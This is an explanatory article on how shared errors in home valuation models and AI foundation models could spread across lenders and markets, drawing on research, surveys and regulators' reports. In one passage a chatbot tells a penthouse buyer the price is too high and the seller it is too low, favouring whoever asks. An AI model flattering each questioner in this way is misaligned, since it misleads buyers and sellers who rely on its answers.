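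Even a perfect AVM would not have prevented the 2008 crisis, because buyers in 2006 were paying the high prices. Better models might have exposed the inflated appraisals, which would have reduced the size of some loans and lenders' losses.

Today's AVMs look more likely to deepen a housing slump than to start one. Their errors mainly affect borrowers with plenty of equity, and prices aren't surging. FHFA reported that they rose by 2.5% in the year to the third quarter of 2026. The concern is that waivers are becoming more common among buyers with small down payments. In March 2026 about 9% of Fannie Mae's purchase loans with LTVs between 80% and 90% had one, up from about 2% a year earlier, according to the Appraisal Institute. These buyers borrow close to the limit, so overvaluing a home means a larger loan. If lenders used waivers for half of such purchases, and the two companies' models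 missed the same turn in prices, a fall of only a few percent would leave many recent buyers owing more than their homes were worth.

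## What shared AI foundation models add to the risk

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac each trained their own AVM, so the two models' errors can coincide only because the companies use similar data and methods. Products built on the same foundation model, a large general AI model such as a language model, can also share errors that come from that model. Companies that have never shared data or vendors can therefore make the same mistake in the same week. Several research teams have measured how often AI models make the same mistakes, but almost never with house prices.

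### How one flaw gets into many products

A developer trains a foundation model on an enormous collection of text or images, and other companies adapt it to their own purposes. Some only write instructions for it, called a prompt. Others fine-tune it by continuing the training on their own examples, which changes its weights, the numbers that determine its output. A company can also leave the weights unchanged and train a simple formula that turns the model's internal signals into an answer, a method called linear probing.

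Suppose three lenders use software from three vendors to judge a home's condition from its listing description, and all three vendors use the same language model. Few texts in the model's training data connected the phrase "sold as is" with serious faults, so the model treats the phrase as neutral. Unless a vendor's own rules or examples happen to correct this flaw, all three lenders will overvalue the same run-down houses.

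The correlation between two products' errors depends on how much of each error comes from the shared model. If each product's error has a spread of 7%, with a 5% part from the shared model and an unrelated 4.9% part of its own, the correlation is the shared part's portion of the variance:

correlation = 5² / 7² = 0.51

If both vendors then cut their own part of the error to 2%, the spread falls to 5.4% and the correlation rises to 0.86. Customers get better estimates, but checking one product against the other becomes almost useless.

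### Shared data and shared models

Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, measured how often several models all fail the same person. They divided the observed share of people whom every model failed by the share expected if the models failed independently. If two models each fail 10% of people, the expected share is 1%, so a score of 3 would mean that both models failed the same 3% of people.

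One test of the effect of shared data used 1,000 German credit records and Census survey records on 3.6 million Americans. Separate models predicted different things about the same person, such as whether they had a job and whether they had health insurance. The models were either all trained on the same people or each trained on its own random sample. Sharing data generally left more people whom every model failed, although there were exceptions and the gap closed as the samples grew. Average error rates were nearly identical either way, so a company that checked only its own accuracy would have missed the difference.

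The results for shared foundation models were mixed. In one test, models had to detect earrings and necklaces in photographs of celebrities. Models based on CLIP, a foundation model for images, failed on the same photographs less often than models trained only on the celebrity photographs. Bommasani and colleagues had expected the opposite. They suggest that the models without CLIP all picked up the quirks of one small collection, while CLIP's much broader training protected against this.

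In a text test with the language model RoBERTa, linear probing produced the most similar failures, as predicted. But a method that left 99.92% of RoBERTa's weights unchanged produced failures no more similar than full fine-tuning, which changed all of them. The share of weights that two products have in common is therefore a poor guide to how similar their errors will be. These models are tiny by today's standards, but the CLIP result has a plausible parallel in housing. Several vendors that each train a model on one county's limited sales data could make more similar errors than vendors that start from a broad foundation model.

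Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, examined mathematically when one data set can produce several models that don't all fail on the same case. If an error comes from random choices made during training, such as the order of the examples, retraining on the same data can remove it. For some kinds of algorithm, the chance that every version fails shrinks exponentially with the number of versions. Retraining doesn't help if the data lack the necessary information.

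Suppose one home in 1,000 stands on leased land, which lowers its value, and five lenders train AVMs on the same 1,000 sales. There is a 37% chance that none of those sales involved leased land, in which case all five AVMs will overvalue such homes. If each lender used a separate set of 1,000 sales, the chance that all five lacked an example would be 0.7%. Cohen and colleagues proved that in the worst case only more data can lower the chance of joint failure, and that each further tenfold cut can require about the same amount of additional data.

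Companies that adapt the same foundation model share its training data and the random choices made in training it. Their estimates can differ only through the data and methods each company adds.

### Models from different developers

Language models from different companies often give the same wrong answers, so buying from different AI developers may offer less protection than it seems to. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same option when both were wrong, using two large sets of multiple-choice questions.

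| Question set | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company gave the same wrong answer more often, by about 7 percentage points on the Hugging Face questions and 2 on Helm. Pairs of accurate models also did so more often than pairs of weak ones, even when the models came from different companies and had different designs. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer 99.87% of the time, although Kim and colleagues found no public statement of any link between them.

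In another test, 20 models rated how well resumes matched job descriptions. The errors of two models of average accuracy from different companies correlated at about 0.65. That is probably an overestimate, because Kim and colleagues measured both models' errors against the same human rating, so any human mistake counted as an error by both models. Comparisons of AVMs have the same problem. If a buyer overpays for a house, every accurate AVM appears to undervalue it.

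The finding about accurate models is less alarming than it sounds. Wrong answers that survive in a strong model tend to be the tempting ones, and a mistake in the answer key makes every model that answers correctly look wrong in the same way. What matters to a lender is how often two models are wrong together. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula, where p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates and r is the correlation between the errors:

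chance that both are wrong = p₁ × p₂ + r × sqrt(p₁(1 − p₁)) × sqrt(p₂(1 − p₂))

| Error rate of each model | Correlation | Chance that both are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.30 | 15.3% |
| 10% | 0.60 | 6.4% |
| 10% | 0.36 | 4.2% |
| 10% | 0.26 | 3.3% |
| 8% | 0.36 | 3.3% |

Two accurate models can be wrong at the same time less often than two weak ones, even if their errors are twice as correlated. The danger is that people check accurate models less, so they may miss the errors the models share.

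The correlations of 0.36 and 0.26 are averages from Gorbett and colleagues' own tests, in which 15 models judged whether statements were true. The first is for two models from the same family, such as two versions of Llama, and the second is for two models from different families. Pairing models from different families barely reduced joint mistakes. Under one way of reading the models' judgments, both models accepted a false statement 9.8% of the time when they came from the same family and 8.9% when they came from different ones. Under another, the rate was slightly higher for different families. The last two rows of the table show that cutting each model's error rate from 10% to 8% would help as much as switching to a different family.

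Taking a vote among many models also helps less than it should. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. The best, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 90.5% right, while a majority vote of all 15 got 84.3%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

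Manrique and colleagues attribute the vote's disappointing accuracy to correlated errors, but the vote also counted weak models equally with strong ones. The 15 models averaged 74.6%, and the vote beat that average by almost 10 points. If their errors had been unrelated, the vote would have been right about 98% of the time. Gorbett and colleagues cite a similar finding that a panel of nine leading models used as judges provides only about two votes' worth of independent information. In the portfolio formula, nine estimates are worth two independent ones when their errors correlate at about 0.44.

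Asking one model the same question repeatedly is an even weaker check. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analyzed 265,000 answers to hard science and mathematics questions, with each model answering each question 50 times. Consistent answers were more often correct, but the link was weak. On 77% of the science questions, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time, and that answer was wrong on 48% of those questions. Ding also found signs that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models share some confident errors. GPT-4.1 is an old model, and newer ones make fewer mistakes on such questions, but a user still can't tell from repetition alone whether an answer is right.

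### Language models as home appraisers

In *On the Performance of LLMs for Real Estate Appraisal*, Geerts, Reusens and colleagues (2025) asked three language models to value 1,000 homes in each of King County (which includes Seattle), Flanders in Belgium, Barcelona and Beijing. For each home, the models received the prices of ten others, five nearby and five similar. For comparison, they also averaged the prices of similar and nearby homes, and trained gradient-boosted trees, the method Cook County uses, on thousands of earlier prices. The table gives the mean error.

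| Method | King County | Flanders | Barcelona | Beijing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (small) | 30% | 45% | 34% | 41% |
| Llama 3.1 (large) | 19% | 34% | 18% | 40% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 19% | 32% | 18% | 41% |
| Average of ten example homes | 21% | 32% | 26% | 38% |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 14% | 26% | 16% | 11% |

Outside Beijing, the two better language models came fairly close to the accuracy of the tree-based models, which had far more data. In King County, GPT-4o-mini's error fell to 13.9%, about the same as the tree-based models' error, when it also received a market report and ten nearby sales.

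Beijing is the most useful case for judging shared error. All three language models missed by about 40%, and the error varied little from home to home, with a standard deviation of 11 to 13 percentage points. Almost every estimate was therefore far off, presumably in the same direction, so averaging the three models would have removed hardly any of the error. Geerts and colleagues attribute the errors partly to strong price trends in the city. The tree-based models, which used sale dates and exact locations, did much better.

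The models' shared origins probably weren't the main cause. Averaging the prices of ten example homes, with no AI, gave an error of 38%. The language models seem to have relied on the same out-of-date prices as the unadjusted average, much like appraisers who don't adjust old comparable sales. Giving the larger Llama model a monthly market report cut its error in Beijing only from 40% to 33%.

The models' price ranges were also far too narrow. Geerts and colleagues asked for ranges that would contain the true price 90% of the time. GPT-4o-mini's ranges contained it 36% of the time in King County and 1% of the time in Beijing, compared with 91% and 85% for ranges built from the tree models' past errors. A lender that accepted only estimates with narrow ranges would have had no protection against pricing errors in Beijing.

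These error rates are out of date because all three models are far behind today's, and current chatbots can look up recent listings. The study also doesn't report how strongly the models' errors correlated home by home. Nobody appears to have published that correlation for current chatbots, or for chatbots and AVMs valuing the same homes.

### What buyers and sellers ask chatbots

The lack of data matters because many people buying and selling homes already consult chatbots. In a Realtor.com survey reported in the Pennsylvania Association of Realtors' *82% of Americans Use AI for Housing Market Information, Says Realtor.com*, ChatGPT (67%) and Gemini (54%) were the most popular AI tools for housing information. The headline overstates the result, because the 1,000 respondents were all buying or selling a home or had done so in the previous two years, according to The Paperless Agent's *How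 to Handle a Seller Who Priced Their Home with ChatGPT*. The same article reports that in a poll for the personal-finance site NerdWallet, 48% of people planning to buy within a year had used AI for the purchase or intended to, and 27% would use it to estimate housing costs.

Some sellers go further and let a chatbot set the price. *A man let ChatGPT sell his home* (Angelo, 2026) describes Robert Levine, a Florida seller who got about $100,000 more than any agent had estimated and closed in five days. One success can't show whether the advice was good, and successes are more likely to make the news.

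A chatbot's answer also depends on how a person asks. Fortune (2026) described a $50 million penthouse sale in New York that nearly collapsed after ChatGPT told the buyer not to pay that much. When the seller asked whether $50 million was too little, ChatGPT said it was. The broker, Ryan Serhant, saved the deal with information about sales that never appeared online.

Buyers and sellers see the same Zestimate, but a chatbot may give them different estimates. If chatbots often favor whoever is asking, their errors will push buyers' and sellers' price expectations apart instead of moving every price in one direction. That would hurt the market through fewer sales and longer waits, but it would not cause a housing bubble. In a boom, though, buyers may also ask leading questions, such as whether they should bid more to avoid losing a house, and the errors on both sides could push prices up.

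There is better evidence that professionals act on AI suggestions. *AI Copilots in Real Estate* (Cong, Hui and Zhou, 2025) studied a tool that China's largest resale housing platform gave its agents in 2019. The tool recommended homes for buyers, drafted replies and listing descriptions, and suggested price changes for sellers. By the end of that year, agents followed about 60% of its suggestions. The platform had around 100,000 agents, so a flaw in the tool's price advice could have reached many listings.

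In one city, the platform blocked the tool for agents in a random half of neighborhoods for about 11 months. Where agents could use it, homes sold faster and at higher prices, and customers gave better ratings. Across 18 cities, the higher prices were associated mainly with use on the buyers' side, while sellers' agents with the tool made smaller, more frequent price cuts. Cong and colleagues conclude that the tool's main benefit was less searching and waiting. Their study covers ordinary conditions and doesn't measure errors in the suggested prices, so it has the same limit as the Pittsburgh study of Zestimates.

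### What financial regulators have said

Regulators described the risk of shared AI errors in 2025 but have since worried more about other dangers. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (April 2025) described how weaknesses common to widely used models could lead many firms to misjudge the same risks. According to a summary by Financial Institutions News, those firms could then misprice credit and lend to the wrong borrowers. Firms that used AI for trading might also take similar positions and run short of funding at the same time.

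In October 2025, the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators internationally, examined financial institutions' reliance on a few outside AI providers (FSB, 2025). It proposed indicators for monitoring this reliance, including how easily a firm could replace its provider.

Those indicators measure dependence on a supplier, which is related to shared error but distinct from it. Every customer notices within minutes when a provider's systems go down, but if its model overvalues homes by 5%, the error may go unnoticed for months. Counting suppliers can also understate the risk of shared error, since Kim and colleagues found that models from different companies often make the same mistakes.

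Action has been slow. Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026) reported in April that the Bank was simulating herding, in which AI trading agents copy one another and worsen a selloff. According to a fuller version of the story in The Star, the UK had not yet used its powers to supervise critical outside suppliers, and the government expected to choose the first companies to supervise by the end of the year. The Bank's financial policy committee had said firms were not yet using advanced AI in ways that would threaten the whole system.

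By the summer, regulators were giving more attention to other AI risks. *Financial stability at risk from artificial intelligence* (Taaffe-Maguire, 2026) reports that the Bank's July assessment named a possible stock market bubble, cyberattacks and AI companies' debt. In an August letter to G20 finance ministers (FSB, 2026), FSB chair Andrew Bailey emphasized cyber risk from the newest models and the resilience of critical suppliers. The FSB also proposed 12 practices for adopting AI, which Linklaters describes as concerning how each institution governs and develops its own AI. The American rule on AVMs also focuses on individual institutions, and neither the rule nor the FSB's practices would reveal errors that institutions share.

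Experiments with AI traders offer mixed support for the Bank's simulations. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) describes a 2025 study in which Hansen and Lee gave language models a classic herding test originally run on finance professionals. Each participant had a private clue and could see what others had chosen. The models followed their own clue 61 to 97% of the time, compared with 46 to 51% for the professionals. The paper also notes that no experiment has tested whether AI agents behave more alike under stress.

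*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) found that, in a simulated market, more capable models made more strongly correlated mistakes, but adding more AI traders always brought prices closer to the true value. *Machine Spirits* (2026) found that leading models usually traded on an asset's underlying value but switched to following the trend when the other traders did. Models that steady a calm market could therefore amplify a boom. Traders in these markets can buy and sell immediately, so the results apply more to mortgage securities than to houses.

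### What housing can teach about foundation models

The clearest similarity between AVMs and language models is overlapping data. AVMs rely on the same county records and listings, and language models learn from much of the same public text. In both cases, a different algorithm trained on the same data is less independent than it seems.

Language models can also create a feedback loop when people post the models' answers in listings, articles and market reports that developers collect to train later models. This loop is slower than the Zestimate's and much harder to trace. Malik and Manzoor could measure the Zestimate's influence because Zillow publishes a figure for each home, but nobody has a record of what chatbots told each buyer and seller.

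People dealing with an iBuyer or a lender can exploit errors in its valuations. Owners accept an iBuyer's offer mainly when it is too high. If many lenders used one language model to judge a home's condition from photographs and descriptions, sellers and brokers would look for wording that raised its estimate. A shared model would stop sellers and brokers from shopping for the most generous lender, but any trick that worked on one lender would work on all of them.

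Housing is also a poor guide to the risk from foundation models because AVM developers mostly train their models separately, so one company's update changes only its own customers' estimates. An update to a foundation model can change hundreds of products at once, including some whose users don't know which model they rely on. One correction can also repair all those products, so Hedden and Raghavan's case for sharing one algorithm is strongest when somebody is looking for the errors.

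Home valuations can also be checked reliably, because homes eventually sell. Sale prices reveal a 5% overvaluation across a city within months. Many uses of foundation models have no such test. A lender that wrongly turns down a borrower never learns that the borrower would have repaid, and a wrong summary of a contract may come to light only if the parties go to court. It is therefore discouraging that no one has published error correlations for AVMs, which should be among the easiest AI systems to test.

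### Would a mix of models help?

The evidence supports mixing data sources more than mixing brands of AI. Kim and colleagues simulated hiring with language models' resume ratings. In one simulation, 20 firms each picked a model at random and interviewed the top quarter of the same applicants. About 20% of applicants got no interview, compared with 0.3% if the firms' rankings had been random and unrelated, though some of those applicants may have been unsuitable. In a second simulation, each firm had one job to fill and each person could take only one. Firms hired the best people when they all used the newest models, even though those models' errors were more alike.

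For a lender, this suggests choosing the most accurate model available and adding a check that uses different information. An inspector who photographs the basement adds facts that a second language model could not get from the listing. Using one language model to grade another's appraisals is a poor substitute for such a check. Kim and colleagues found that AI judges overstated the accuracy of weaker models, because a judge marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have made the same mistake.

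### Testing for shared errors

Kim and colleagues recommend that organizations that already test models also report how correlated the models' errors are. This would take little extra work, because testers usually give every model the same questions. If FHFA compared Fannie Mae's and Freddie Mac's AVMs each month, it could also use the main chatbots to value the same homes before their owners listed them.

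Testing a foundation model against past slumps is harder than testing an AVM. A developer can retrain an AVM on sales up to June 2022 and check how accurately it would have valued homes that autumn. A current language model has been trained on articles describing that autumn's prices, and may also have been trained on some of the sale prices. Only a version from before the slump would give a fair result, and it would no longer represent the product in use.

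Some shared errors can be detected without knowing the right answer. Gorbett and colleagues gave models pairs of opposite statements, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72." A model that accepts both must be wrong about one, so two models that both accept the pair share an error. After adjusting for the models' tendency to answer yes, the researchers used this check to detect 30 to 78% of the false statements that both models accepted, depending on the data set.

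A lender could check two models for contradictions by asking them whether house A is worth more than house B, then asking the reverse. A model that overvalues every house in a city by 5% would rank the houses consistently and pass, so the check misses the kind of error that is most dangerous in a falling market.

### Limits on automated action

Limits on what software can do without approval reduce the damage from an undetected error. Suppose a company buys 100 homes a week, and it takes 20 weeks for resales to show whether its estimates are right. If the estimates are too high and it loses $20,000 a home, it will lose $40 million on the 2,000 homes it has bought by then. A cap of 25 homes a week until the first resales would reduce that loss to $10 million.

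However, if the estimates are right and each home earns $8,000, the cap costs the company $12 million in profit. On these figures, the cap is worthwhile for the company only if the estimates have more than about a 29% chance of being wrong. A company that puts the chance at 10% will reasonably refuse the cap. Its calculation leaves out any losses to neighbors and lenders, so if those are large, regulators have a reason to impose a limit that the company would not choose.

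A rule could limit the share of home equity lines of credit that a lender may freeze in one week because of an automated estimate alone. Lenders could still act at once on missed payments or a fresh appraisal. The limit would spread the freezes over a longer period and leave time to discover whether several models had overreacted to the same few distressed sales. It would also leave lenders exposed for longer if prices had really fallen.

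Requiring a person to approve each decision is a weaker safeguard than it appears. Mortgage appraisers who know the contract price usually confirm it, and the Chinese agents followed most of their AI tool's suggestions. A reviewer is more likely to catch a shared error if she writes down her own estimate before seeing the software's.
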